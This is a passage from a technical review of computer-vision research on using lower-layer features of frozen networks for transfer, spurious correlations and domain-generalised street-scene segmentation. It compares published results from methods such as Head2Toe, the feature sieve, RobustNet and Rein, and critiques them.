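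The fine-tuned network therefore adds a weighted sum of activations from all layers to the original output. A linear classifier on all the activations computes the same kind of sum, but its weights are fixed, whereas the fine-tuned network's weights $c_i(x)$ can differ from picture to picture. The two are equivalent only if $c_i(x)$ hardly varies, and Evci and colleagues assume this when motivating their method.

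Head2Toe then works as follows:

1. Run the training pictures through the frozen network and record the activations at every layer. Average neighbouring positions so that each layer contributes a manageable number of features, and scale each layer's vector to length 1.
2. Join the vectors end to end and train a linear classifier on the result, with a group-lasso penalty on its weights.
3. Score each feature by the size of its weights, and keep the fraction of features with the highest scores. Cross-validation on the training set determines the fraction.
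4. Discard the classifier and train a new one, without a penalty, on the features that remain.

If $w_{ij}$ is now the weight from feature $i$ to class $j$, the score and the penalty are

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_i s_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With two classes, a feature with weights $(0.3, -0.4)$ scores 0.5. The usual squared penalty hardly affects weights that are already small, but this one pushes every feature's score down equally hard at any size, so the scores of features that contribute little end up near zero. It also treats a feature's weights for all classes as one group, so they shrink together.

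The scores are comparable only if the features have similar ranges. A feature whose values are ten times larger needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect, so it gets a lower score. Step 1 evens out the ranges across layers but not among features within a layer. Evci and colleagues found that scaling by layer worked better than scaling each feature separately.

They tested the method on 19 classification tasks with 1,000 training pictures each. Both networks had trained on ImageNet.

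| Average accuracy over 19 tasks | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| whole network trained from scratch | 42.1% | 32.8% |
| linear probe, penultimate layer | 57.0% | 52.8% |
| linear probe, all layers, $\ell_1$ penalty | 64.6% | 62.4% |
| Head2Toe | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| fine-tuning | 63.6% | 63.2% |

Most of the gain over the ordinary probe comes from giving the classifier access to all layers, and selecting features adds only about a point. On the ResNet-50, Head2Toe used about 0.5% as much computation as fine-tuning. Its 2.2-point lead over fine-tuning is less certain, because Evci and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for Head2Toe but only 4 for fine-tuning, which takes far more computation per run.

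In a separate test, choosing individual features worked better than choosing whole layers, and accuracy was highest with about 1,000 of the 29,800 features. Features chosen for one task usually did worse on another. This agrees with Uselis and Oh's finding that the best layer often changes between datasets, and suggests that no fixed set of lower-layer features would work everywhere.

### Distance from the pretraining data

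Evci and colleagues measured how closely a task matches ImageNet by its domain affinity, which is the accuracy of a linear probe on the penultimate layer minus the accuracy of a network trained from scratch. A high value means that the pretrained features help a lot. Here are six of the ResNet-50 results, with affinities calculated from the published accuracies:

| Task | Domain affinity | Linear probe | Head2Toe | Fine-tuning |
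|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet breeds | 74.1 | 87.4% | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.5 | 48.5% | 47.1% | 33.2% |
| land use in satellite pictures | 7.6 | 92.4% | 94.3% | 92.5% |
| house numbers | −11.8 | 47.5% | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| distance to objects in rendered scenes | −14.9 | 39.9% | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| position of a simple drawn shape | −47.5 | 40.4% | 64.9% | 94.8% |

Compared with the ordinary probe, Head2Toe gains nothing on pets and CIFAR-100 but 36.6 points on house numbers. Its advantage is largest where the new labels have little to do with naming objects. The last row shows the limit of the conjecture about fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch reached 87.9% on that task, far more than Head2Toe, so the network must have learned something during fine-tuning that no fixed weighting of the existing features provided.

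Part of this relationship is built into the measure, as with transfer difficulty in the study by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, because affinity and gain both depend on the linear probe's accuracy. The pattern is probably real, since the tasks with low affinity are mostly ones a person would also call unlike ImageNet, but a measure of distance that doesn't involve the probe would test it more fairly.

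Evci and colleagues added the features of one other layer to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, choosing the layer that gave the best test accuracy for each task. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on average. As a control, they replaced the extra layer with the penultimate layer of a second ResNet-50 that differed only in its random starting point, and accuracy was only about 1 point lower than with the extra layer. Much of the average gain could therefore come from having twice as many features, whatever their source. The remaining point also includes the advantage of choosing the layer on the test data.

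All of these tasks test transfer, so they don't show whether features from several layers help a classifier that has learned to rely on the background.

### Adding lower-layer features to last-layer retraining

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, combined Head2Toe with DFR, which refits only the final classifier on group-balanced data. They trained a ResNet-50 on the ordinary training set, used group-balanced images to select features from all layers, and fitted the final classifier to those features using balanced held-out images. The table shows worst-group accuracy over five random seeds. HAM10000 is a dataset of skin-lesion photographs.

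| Dataset | DFR | Head2Toe with DFR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 85.99% ± 0.74 | 88.59% ± 0.48 | +2.60 |
| HAM10000 | 67.31% ± 2.61 | 69.69% ± 1.84 | +2.38 |
| Waterbirds | 92.76% ± 0.37 | 90.85% ± 0.45 | −1.91 |

The spreads overlap on HAM10000. If they are standard deviations over the seeds, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors on HAM10000, compared with 6.6 on CelebA and 7.3 on Waterbirds. In that case, the loss on Waterbirds is as well established as the gain on CelebA, although Hameed and colleagues describe the Waterbirds result as very close to DFR's. They point out that a network pretrained on ImageNet already has most of the features Waterbirds needs.

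That explains why there was little to gain but not why accuracy fell. One possible cause is the small size of the group-balanced Waterbirds sample. When the method scores a large pool of features on so few examples, some will match the labels by chance. The ordinary DFR classifier chooses among 2,048 features, so it is less likely to pick features that match by chance.

The gain on CelebA depends on the baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 88.3% for DFR alone, only 0.3 points below the combined method here. The two implementations of DFR therefore differ by almost as much as the extra layers seem to add. The comparison by Hameed and colleagues is still fairer because they ran both methods themselves. Uselis and Oh also found a gain on CelebA, of 1.1 points, using a single lower layer.

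On HAM10000, most of the selected features in the top 5% came from the deep layers and very few from the early ones, and the other datasets showed similar trends. The features that usefully add to the penultimate layer therefore seem to come mostly from layers a short way below it.

When Hameed and colleagues selected features on data with the original group imbalance, more of the chosen features came from lower layers. They attribute this to strong spurious features in those layers. The explanation is plausible, since Tsoy and Konstantinov found that networks encode a simple shortcut such as a corner digit early on. But Hameed and colleagues didn't check what the extra features respond to. Training a probe to predict the spurious attribute from the features that only the unbalanced selection picks would test this. If Hameed and colleagues are right, access to lower layers is risky without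 group labels, because the selection step will favour shortcuts that predict the training labels well.

Hameed and colleagues saw improvements only when the balanced pictures were also new to the network. This complements Hill and colleagues' finding that new pictures didn't help unless they were also more balanced than the training set.

### Earlier networks that classify from several layers

Classifying from several layers is an older idea than Head2Toe. In *DeepConsensus* (Li, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), several layers each vote on the class. For each of these layers, the network transforms the activations, sums them over all positions in the image, and compares the resulting vector with a learned prototype for each class. An additional prototype lets a layer abstain. The final score for each class is the weighted sum of its similarity scores across layers.

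They trained small networks on clean pictures, mainly of handwritten digits and letters, and tested them on pictures that they had moved, enlarged, blurred or made noisy. On digits, the new networks did better than ordinary ones under all four changes, by far most clearly on moved pictures. But the result for moved pictures is weak evidence about whether lower layers help, because the new networks add up activations over all positions, which discards most information about where the digit is, while the ordinary networks ended in fully connected layers that depend on position. The advantage was much smaller for blur and noise, where this argument doesn't apply. Summing the layers' votes was more accurate than using any single layer's vote, as expected of an ensemble whose members make different mistakes.

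Ballas and Diou (2022), in *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Robust OOD Image Classification*, adapted hypercolumns, which stack the activations of several layers at the same position in the picture. They resized the outputs of many layers of a ResNet-18 to a common grid, took the maximum over large regions, joined the results and trained a classifier on them. They used NICO, a dataset of about 25,000 pictures of animals and vehicles in labelled contexts, such as an aeroplane on grass. For each class, they trained on some contexts and tested on the others.

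| Contexts held out per class | ResNet-18 | With hypercolumns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.6% | 82.8% | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 78.1% | 81.3% | 3.2 points |
| 7 | 78.9% | 83.0% | 4.1 points |

Their text gives the last gain as 2.4 points, which doesn't match their table. Both networks did slightly better with seven contexts held out than with five, although they had fewer contexts to learn from, so differences between splits are probably around a point or more. The three gains are larger than that and consistent. However, in both DeepConsensus and the hypercolumn network, the classifier sends error signals directly to the lower layers, which changes how the network trains. Their gains might therefore come from lower layers that learned better features, and they don't show that an ordinary network's lower layers already held those features.

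### Attention over the layers of a vision transformer

Recent methods keep the network frozen and replace the linear probe with a small trained module. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, take two vectors from each block of a vision transformer, the class token and the average of the patch vectors. A network with 12 blocks therefore gives 24 vectors, $h_1, \dots, h_{24}$. The module computes a weight $a_m$ for each and adds them up:

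$$a_m = \mathrm{softmax}_m\!\left(\frac{q \cdot W_K h_m}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_{\text{fused}} = \sum_m a_m\, W_V h_m$$

Here $q$ is a learned vector that represents what the task needs, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of $q$. The full module runs several copies of this step in parallel and feeds the joined results to a linear classifier. It can weight the layers differently for each picture, whereas a linear probe on the joined vectors uses the same weights for every picture.

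They tested nine pretrained transformers on 20 datasets. The attention module on all layers beat a linear probe on the last class token by an average of 5.54 points. Averaging their published results for the other probes shows where the improvement comes from:

| What the probe reads | Linear probe | Attention module |
|---|---|---|
| class token and patch average, last layer | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| class token and patch average, all layers | +3.8 | +5.5 |
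| every patch vector and the class token, last layer | | +5.3 |

With the attention module, adding the lower layers' summary vectors gains another 3.7 points. However, reading all the patch vectors of the last layer, without any lower layer, gives almost the same improvement (bottom row). So for these networks, a weak class-token probe is poor evidence that the upper layers have discarded anything.

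Which option helps more depends on the dataset. Reading all the last layer's patches gained more on house numbers (30.3 points, compared with 27.3), traffic signs (18.0 and 13.5) and car models (9.0 and 6.4), where small details in particular places matter. Reading all layers gained more on medical pictures of the retina (6.9 and 1.9), facial expressions (10.1 and 7.7) and guessing the country where a photograph was taken (5.0 and −0.8). On these last three datasets, the lower layers may contain something that the final layer's patches lack. The patch probe may also overfit more because it has 257 vectors to choose from rather than 24, which is how Ciernik and colleagues explain its less stable results.

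On CIFAR and pet breeds, the module put most of its weight on the last layers, and the gains were small, from 0.3 points on pets to 3.3 on CIFAR-100. On satellite images and facial expressions, it put more weight on the patch averages of intermediate layers. According to the ICML conference slides, *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, training was 36 times faster than fine-tuning. Like Head2Toe's results, these measure transfer.

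Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea under distribution shift in *Vertical Fusion*. They joined the class tokens of all 12 blocks and trained a small network to compress them to 256 numbers, with a penalty for correlation between those numbers. On 16 datasets, they also trained a non-linear probe at every block of a DINOv2 transformer, and at least one lower probe was right on 18% to 76% of the images that the last probe got wrong. They call this recoverability, and it motivated their method.

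These percentages overstate how much useful information the lower layers contain. When there are only two classes, any probe that disagrees with a wrong answer is right. On a two-class dataset of tissue pictures, the probe on the first block was right on 1,794 of the last block's 4,202 errors. These pictures count as recovered, even though 43% is worse than random guessing. The 18% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, is more informative, but it also doesn't account for pictures that the last probe gets right and the lower ones get wrong.

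The fused classifier is a better test, because it has to decide which layers to trust. Its average accuracy over the 16 ordinary datasets was 91.4%, compared with 89.5% for the best single layer. Using only the upper half of the layers reduced accuracy by just 0.3 points in a comparison on nine of those datasets. Under shift the gains were smaller:

| Dataset | Best single layer | Fusion of all layers |
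|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Waterbirds | 94.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet (200 classes), corrupted | 66.8% | 67.6% |

The CelebA and Waterbirds figures are plain accuracy, not worst-group accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether fusion reduces reliance on a shortcut. The corruption results are more useful, and suggest that a classifier using all layers does about as well as the best single layer or slightly better. This helps in practice because nobody has to pick the layer, and Di Salvo and colleagues designed the method to need no data from the shifted distribution.

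### Suppressing easy features in the lower layers

All these methods treat lower layers as a source of useful features. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) instead treat them as the source of shortcuts. They assume that simplicity bias begins in the lower layers and that easy features then spread upwards, so they change those layers during training.

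They attach a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternate between two steps:

1. Train the main network on the labels as usual. At the same time, train the auxiliary network to predict the label from the intermediate layer, without letting its error signal change the main network. It learns whatever predictive features are already available there.
2. After a set number of training steps, freeze the auxiliary network and change only the main network's layers below it, so that the auxiliary network can no longer predict the label.

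If $p_k$ is the probability that the auxiliary network gives to class $k$, and there are $n$ classes, the loss in the erasing step is

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_k$$

which is lowest when every class has probability $1/n$. The position and size of the auxiliary network control how complex a feature it can find and therefore erase.

Tiwari and Shenoy fitted linear probes at several layers of a ResNet-50 trained on images that stack a digit and a vehicle, like those of Shah and colleagues, where either half predicts the label. After ordinary training, probes could distinguish cars from trucks to some extent in the earlier layers, but the later layers suppressed the difference. This is direct evidence that a higher layer can drop a predictive feature that a lower layer holds, at least when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly. With the sieve, the digits became harder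 for the probes to distinguish in the early layers, and the vehicles became easier to distinguish in the later ones.

The final classifier benefited much less. When the digits were random, accuracy was 58.1% after ordinary training and 62.4% with the sieve, where guessing gives 50%. So the sieve stopped the network from relying on digits, but the network still learned little about vehicles. The sieve worked far better when the hard feature was a digit's shape and the easy one its colour, raising the corresponding accuracy from 57.0% to 99.5%.

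On photographs, Tiwari and Shenoy used the sieve to train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-9 and tested it on ImageNet-A. It reached 39.98% accuracy (± 0.81 over five runs), compared with 35.97% for the best competing method. Ordinary training reached 24.9%, or 34.2% when it started from a self-supervised network, so the choice of starting network can make a bigger difference than the sieve's 4-point lead over its closest competitor. The sieve also raised accuracy on ImageNet-9 itself, to 97.8%, and didn't need labels for the shortcut.

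The sieve erases whatever is easy to read at the chosen layer, whether it is a shortcut or a core feature. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that the easy feature is sometimes the better one, and they use validation accuracy to choose how much to erase. But if the validation pictures contain the same shortcut as the training set, validation accuracy will favour keeping it. On a dataset of human activities with misleading backgrounds, the sieve reached 65.8% when the validation pictures came from the training distribution and 72.1% when they came from the shifted one.

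The results from the sieve and Head2Toe are compatible because lower layers can hold both the shortcut and a core feature that later layers drop. A classifier that uses those layers has access to both, so the result depends on the data used to set its weights. This fits the finding by Hameed and colleagues that the selected features differ between balanced and unbalanced data.

### Retraining only some of the layers

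Another approach still classifies from the final layer's features but retrains only part of the network. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues continued training one group of layers on a small labelled sample of shifted data and froze the rest. Tuning only the first layers worked best for corrupted images. A middle group worked best when the test set contained new subtypes of the same classes, such as different breeds of dog, and the last layer worked best for spurious correlations. Tuning the best group matched or beat tuning the whole network. Their explanation is that a network can lose information from pretraining when all its weights adapt to a small sample.

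Two earlier results fit this pattern. Tsoy and Konstantinov traced most of the damage from shortcuts to the final classifier, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting the classifier helped far less with corruptions than training the whole network did. Corruption changes the output of the first filters, so every later layer receives unfamiliar input. If retraining the first layers restores their normal input, the upper layers can work as before. In that case, the upper layers never discarded the features the task needs, and using a lower layer's features helps only because the distortion has passed through fewer layers.

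But a repair that works at one layer doesn't prove that the fault is there. In the toy Waterbirds network, the fault is in the classifier, which gives the background too much weight. Training an earlier layer to output 0 for the background would work as well as reweighting the classifier. Surgical fine-tuning shows which repair works best with few labels, and that depends on how many weights need adjusting as well as where the fault is.

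### Labels, layers and gains compared

The table puts the methods side by side. The baselines differ, so the gains can't rank them.

| Method | Labels needed | Layers used | Benchmark | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head2Toe | 1,000 from the new task | selected features from all | 19 transfer tasks, ResNet-50 | +8.8 points over a linear probe |
| Head2Toe with DFR | group-balanced, held out | selected features from all, mostly deep | CelebA, HAM10000, Waterbirds (worst group) | +2.6, +2.4, −1.9 over DFR |
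| DeepConsensus | training set only | several, each with a vote | altered digits and letters | clear for moved pictures, smaller for blur and noise |
| Hypercolumns | training set only | many, joined | NICO, unseen contexts | +3.2 to +4.1 over a ResNet-18 |
| Attentive fusion | from the new task | summary vectors from all | 20 transfer datasets | +5.5 over a linear probe |
| Vertical fusion | training set only | class tokens from all | 5 shifted datasets (plain accuracy) | +0.8 over the best single layer |
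| Feature sieve | training and validation sets, no shortcut labels | classifies from the last, erases in lower ones | ImageNet-A | +4.0 over the best competitor |
| Surgical fine-tuning | a small shifted sample | retrains one group | several kinds of shift | equal to or better than full fine-tuning |

Only the combination of Head2Toe and DFR tests whether a frozen network's lower layers improve worst-group accuracy once the last layer has also been fitted to balanced data. It gives one clear gain, one uncertain gain and one clear loss. Whitening might change this result, because it would let the penultimate layer's probe use low-variance features before lower-layer features are added. A useful experiment would whiten the features in both methods, fit them to the same balanced images, and test them on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts.

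## Street-scene segmentation across cities, weather and simulators

The methods so far give each picture one label. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, turning a photograph taken from a car into a map of road, pavement, people and sky. An image classifier can work from the top layer alone, but a segmentation network often can't, because the top of a ResNet may keep only one position for each 16×16 block of pixels, and a distant traffic light can be smaller than that. The widely used DeepLabV3+ therefore combines the output of the last ResNet stage with that of the first, which has a much finer grid. It is an open question whether lower-layer features still help when the city, the weather or the camera changes.

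### Datasets and the score

Labelling every pixel by hand is slow, but a game engine can output each pixel's class along with the picture, so researchers often train on simulated scenes and test on real ones. In domain generalisation, the network never trains on pictures from the test dataset. Domain adaptation is easier because the network also trains on unlabelled pictures from the test domain.

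| Dataset | Pictures | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GTAV, also called GTA5 | scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* | 24,966 |
| SYNTHIA | rendered street scenes | 9,400 |
| Cityscapes | daytime photographs from 50 cities, mostly German | 2,975 for training, 500 for validation |
| BDD100K | US roads, some at night or in snow | 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation |
| Mapillary | streets around the world | 18,000 for training, 2,000 for validation |
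| ACDC | fog, rain, snow and night | 1,600 for training, 406 for validation, 2,000 for testing |

The classes stay the same, so these are shifts within a task. Unlike UrbanCars, these datasets have no planted shortcut. Lighting, cameras, road layouts and car models all change together, so nobody can say exactly which change causes a given error.

The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, let TP be the number of pixels that the network correctly gives to the class, FP the number it wrongly gives to it, and FN the number it misses. Then

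$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

and mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose that 90 of 100 pixels are road and 10 are bicycle, and that the network labels 5 pixels as bicycle, 4 of them correctly. For bicycle, the IoU is $4/(4+1+6) = 36\%$. For road, it is $89/(89+6+1) = 93\%$. The mIoU is 65%, although 93% of the pixels have the right label. As with worst-group accuracy, a small class that the network handles badly can lower the score a great deal.

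### Colour and lighting in the lower layers

One view is that lower layers mostly carry the things that change between datasets. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNet*, tried to remove colour and lighting from those layers without removing the content of the scene. They started from a finding in research on artistic style transfer, that the style of a picture shows up in how strongly a layer's channels vary together. (A channel is the set of responses of one filter at every position.)

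They first apply instance normalisation, which rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1 within each picture. If $X_s$ is the rescaled output of a layer with $C$ channels on a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_s = \frac{1}{HW} X_s X_s^\top$$

Each entry off the diagonal gives the correlation between two channels. Whitening would push all of these entries to zero. Earlier in the report, whitening helped a probe use low-variance features, but here the aim is to get rid of information, and the correlations encode content as well as style. Choi and colleagues therefore whiten selectively:

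1. Train the network for five epochs with instance normalisation and no whitening.
2. Run each training picture through the network twice, once as it is and once with altered colours and some blur. Measure how much each entry of $\Sigma_s$ changes, and average over the pictures.
3. Sort the entries into three clusters by this sensitivity. Treat the least sensitive cluster as content and the other two as style.
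4. Continue training with an added penalty on the absolute size of the style entries only.

If one entry goes from 0.60 to 0.20 when the colours change, its variance over the two copies is 0.04. An entry that goes from 0.50 to 0.48 has a variance of 0.0001. The first would probably count as style and the second as content.

The table gives the mIoU of a ResNet-50 trained on GTAV, averaged over three runs. IBN-Net is an earlier method that adds instance normalisation without whitening.

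| Method | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | GTAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 73.5 |
| IBN-Net | 33.9 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 72.9 |
| whitening of all entries | 33.2 | 32.7 | 37.4 | 72.1 |
| selective whitening | 36.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 72.1 |

When the network was trained on simulator images, selective whitening gained 8 to 12 points on real photographs and lost about one point on the simulator. When it was trained on Cityscapes instead, the gains were 5.8 points on BDD100K and 7.0 on Mapillary. Instance normalisation alone accounted for most of the improvement, and whitening every covariance entry added nothing further on average.

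The remaining advantage over IBN-Net also depends on the number of clusters. It averages 2.7 points with three clusters but only 0.6 to 2.0 with the four other numbers Choi and colleagues tried. They compared these settings on the same validation sets they used for the main results, so the 2.7 figure is probably somewhat too high.

To see what the penalty removes, they trained a decoder to reconstruct images from an ordinary network's features, then gave it features from the whitened network. The reconstructions kept the layout of the scene, but colours and lighting faded. This suggests that the penalty removes colour and lighting information, but the decoder had never trained on the whitened network's features, so colour could also fade because that network stores it differently.

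These results support the idea that early layers encode lighting in a form that harms generalisation, but they don't show that early layers are worse in this respect than later ones. Choi and colleagues followed IBN-Net in applying the penalty to the first convolution and the first two ResNet stages, and did not compare this with whitening higher layers. Their decoder still uses the output of the first stage, so the improvement came from whitening lower-layer features rather than discarding them.

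### Edges in the lower layers

Lower layers also hold the fine detail that deep layers lose. *Shallow Features Guide Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation at Class Boundaries* (Cardace, Zama Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) uses this detail to sharpen the outlines of objects.

The problem arises when a network enlarges its coarse top-level grid to the size of the picture. If one grid position covers part of a pole and part of the sky behind it, its features mix the two, and every pixel that takes its value from that position gets the same mixture. Positions further inside the pole or further into the sky have unmixed features, which the network could copy if it could determine in which direction they lie.

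Cardace and colleagues add a small module that takes a shallow feature map and outputs an arrow $D(p)$ for every position $p$. If $A$ is the enlarged top-level feature map, the refined one is

$$A_f(p) = A(p + D(p))$$

with interpolation where $p + D(p)$ falls between grid points. The shallow features therefore determine only where to copy from. The classifier works on the copied deep features, which is quite different from attaching a probe to a lower layer.

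A second module predicts the boundaries between classes from the same shallow features. It trains on simulated pictures, where the labels give the boundaries, and on unlabelled Cityscapes pictures, where the network's own predictions serve as labels. This pushes the shallow features to represent outlines in the same way in both datasets. Because the method trains on pictures from the target dataset, its scores can't be compared with those of Choi and colleagues.

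The table shows the mIoU on Cityscapes as Cardace and colleagues add one component after another to a ResNet-101.

| Training | From GTA5 | From SYNTHIA |
|---|---|---|
| simulated pictures restyled to look like Cityscapes | 47.3 | 41.6 |
| plus the network's own labels for Cityscapes pictures | 49.8 | 43.5 |
| plus objects cut from Cityscapes pictures and pasted into others | 52.0 | 46.4 |
| plus shallow-feature guidance | 52.6 | 46.9 |
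| a plain network trained on the resulting labels | 53.5 | 48.4 |
| trained with real Cityscapes labels | 63.8 | 65.1 |

Guidance from shallow features adds 0.6 and 0.5 points, much less than the pasted objects. Cardace and colleagues also moved the module to different levels of the network. The score was 52.6% with the module at the first convolutional level, 51.6% at the second, 51.8% at the third and 52.0% without it. Guidance from the second or third level was therefore slightly worse than none.

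This is the most direct comparison of layers here, and it favours the shallowest one. But the differences are at most one percentage point, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. It also gives both 52.0% and 52.2% for what appears to be the same network without the module. The evidence is a little better near class boundaries. On pixels within 4 to 20 pixels of a boundary, the full method beat the competing ones at every width.

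The best network, in the fifth row, is an ordinary DeepLab-v2 without a guidance module, trained on labels the guided network produced. Shallow features thus helped make better training labels, and the final network doesn't need the arrows at test time.

The two papers are compatible. The boundary between a pole and the sky stays in the same place whether the day is bright or dull, but the colours on either side change. Lower layers contain information about both, and each method is designed to use the boundary without depending on the colours.

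### Refining the layers of a frozen foundation model

Most recent work starts from foundation models, large networks pretrained on very large collections of pictures. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, compared five of them and introduced a method called Rein, which leaves the pretrained weights frozen and adjusts the features on their way from each layer to the next:

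$$f_{i+1} = L_{i+1}(f_i + \Delta f_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the output of layer $i$, $L_{i+1}$ is the next frozen layer, and $\Delta f_i$ is a learned correction. Rein keeps 100 learned vectors for each layer. It compares each patch's features with these vectors to form a weighted mixture of them, which two small learned maps turn into the correction. The first vector receives a weight but is left out of the mixture, so most of the weight can go to it when a patch needs little change. All layers share the two maps, which keeps the trained weights in the large models to about 3 million, compared with some 300 million frozen ones.

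The table shows the mIoU after training on GTAV, averaged over Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. In all three versions, the segmentation decoder on top is trained too.

| Pretrained network | All weights trained | Frozen | Frozen, with Rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 51.1 | 52.4 | 57.4 |
| MAE | 54.2 | 43.0 | 54.3 |
| SAM | 56.9 | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| EVA02 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| DINOv2 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |

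Rein beats the plain frozen network by 3 to 11 points and does at least as well as training all the weights, even though full training fits the simulated images better. Wei and colleagues suggest that full training also makes the network lose some of what it learned in pretraining. On Cityscapes, a fully trained DINOv2 scored 44.5% on pavements, compared with 55.2% for the frozen one. But on trains the fully trained network scored 81.0% and the frozen one 47.7%, so the frozen features also lack some useful information.

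These gains show that adjusting frozen features inside the network improves them, but Rein adjusts every layer at once. Wei and colleagues varied the number of learned vectors, the number of weights that define them, and which parts of the method were included, such as the shared maps. Those tests don't show whether adjusting layer 3 matters more than adjusting layer 20.

Refinement does not make a network robust to every distribution shift. After training on Cityscapes, DINOv2 with Rein averaged 60.0% on images with 16 kinds of corruption at full strength, close to the 59.4% of HGFormer, an earlier transformer. Under Gaussian noise, however, it reached only 6.2%, compared with 27.2% for HGFormer.

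### Spectral fusion and noise suppression

Two later methods work with frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a feature map as a sum of waves across the picture. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as overall brightness, and high frequencies describe edges and texture. Every layer's feature map contains both, so low frequencies are not specific to lower layers.

Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, combine two frozen networks, CLIP and DINOv2. At several depths, learned vectors gather information from both networks. In parallel, a small module multiplies each frequency in the feature maps by a number between 0 and 1, so it can suppress frequencies that vary with weather or lighting. The method then adds the two results. In the decoder, it rescales each feature map using the mean and spread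 of only its low frequencies, then weights the frequencies again.

The models were trained on Cityscapes, and their results were averaged over BDD100K and Mapillary. The score was 70.9% without the fusion and decoder modules, 71.7% with only the fusion module, 71.2% with only the decoder module, and 73.0% with both. Rescaling by the slow waves was only 0.5 points better than ordinary instance normalisation in the same place, so the simple operation behind IBN-Net still provides much of the benefit.

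Their results for bad weather are harder to interpret. On ACDC, they list Rein at 55.9% at night and 70.6% in snow, and their own method at 57.9% and 75.3%. Wei and colleagues report 70.6% at night and 79.5% in snow for Rein on the ACDC test set. The gap may come from using different parts of the dataset or different settings, but until someone explains it, the baseline for the claim of better robustness to bad weather is uncertain.

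In *IELDG*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim to suppress "domain-specific noise", by which they mean defects such as ragged outlines in generated training pictures and in the network's predictions, not noisy features in the lower layers. During training, they pass the decoder's feature maps through filters that exaggerate abrupt local changes. This makes the defects raise the loss more, so the network learns to avoid them. The filters aren't needed at test time. A separate module merges coarse and fine feature maps. It splits each map into the strength of its waves (amplitude) and their position (phase), and learns how much amplitude and phase to take from each map.

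When trained on GTAV, the full method improved by 1.6 points on Rein and by 1.2 on SoMA, a similar method that tunes DINOv2 by training few weights. With two more simulators in the training set, the gains shrank to 0.8 and 0.5. Part of the gain may come from the 5,000 generated images that Fan and colleagues added to their method's training data but not to the baselines'.

The next table puts the methods trained on GTAV together.

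| Method | Pretrained network | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 29.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 27.4 |
| Choi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 40.3 | 37.4 |
| frozen network, trained decoder | DINOv2 | 63.3 | 56.1 | 63.9 | 61.1 |
| Wei and colleagues | DINOv2 | 66.4 | 60.4 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Fan and colleagues, with SoMA | DINOv2 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
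| Bai and colleagues | DINOv2 and CLIP | 71.3 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 68.6 |

By far the largest gain, about 24 points, comes with the switch from a whitened ResNet-50 to a frozen DINOv2. The decoder and network size changed at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to pretraining alone. DINOv2's pretraining images may also have included street scenes much like those in the tests. Even so, the choice of pretrained network seems to matter far more than any special treatment of its layers.

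None of the comparisons described here isolates what lower-layer features contribute to a frozen foundation model. Adding a fusion module changes several depths at once and also adds trainable weights. A cleaner experiment would keep DINOv2 frozen and train the same decoder on GTAV twice, once on four copies of the last layer's output and once on the outputs of four different depths, so that the number of trainable weights stays the same. One could also leave out one depth at a time, and choose all settings on held-out simulator images, keeping the real datasets only for testing.

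### Detecting unknown objects on the road

A segmentation network has to assign every pixel to one of its known classes, even if the pixel belongs to an object outside those classes, such as a sheep or a fallen box. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) train a separate detector for such objects and compare layers.

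They paste objects from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, into Cityscapes pictures and run the result through a frozen DINOv2 with 24 layers. A small network then looks at the features of one patch at a time, taken from a single layer, and learns to tell pasted objects from the original scene. Its output for each patch is two non-negative numbers, the evidence $e_1$ that the object is unknown and the evidence $e_0$ that it is known. The score is

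$$\frac{e_1 + 1}{e_0 + 1}$$

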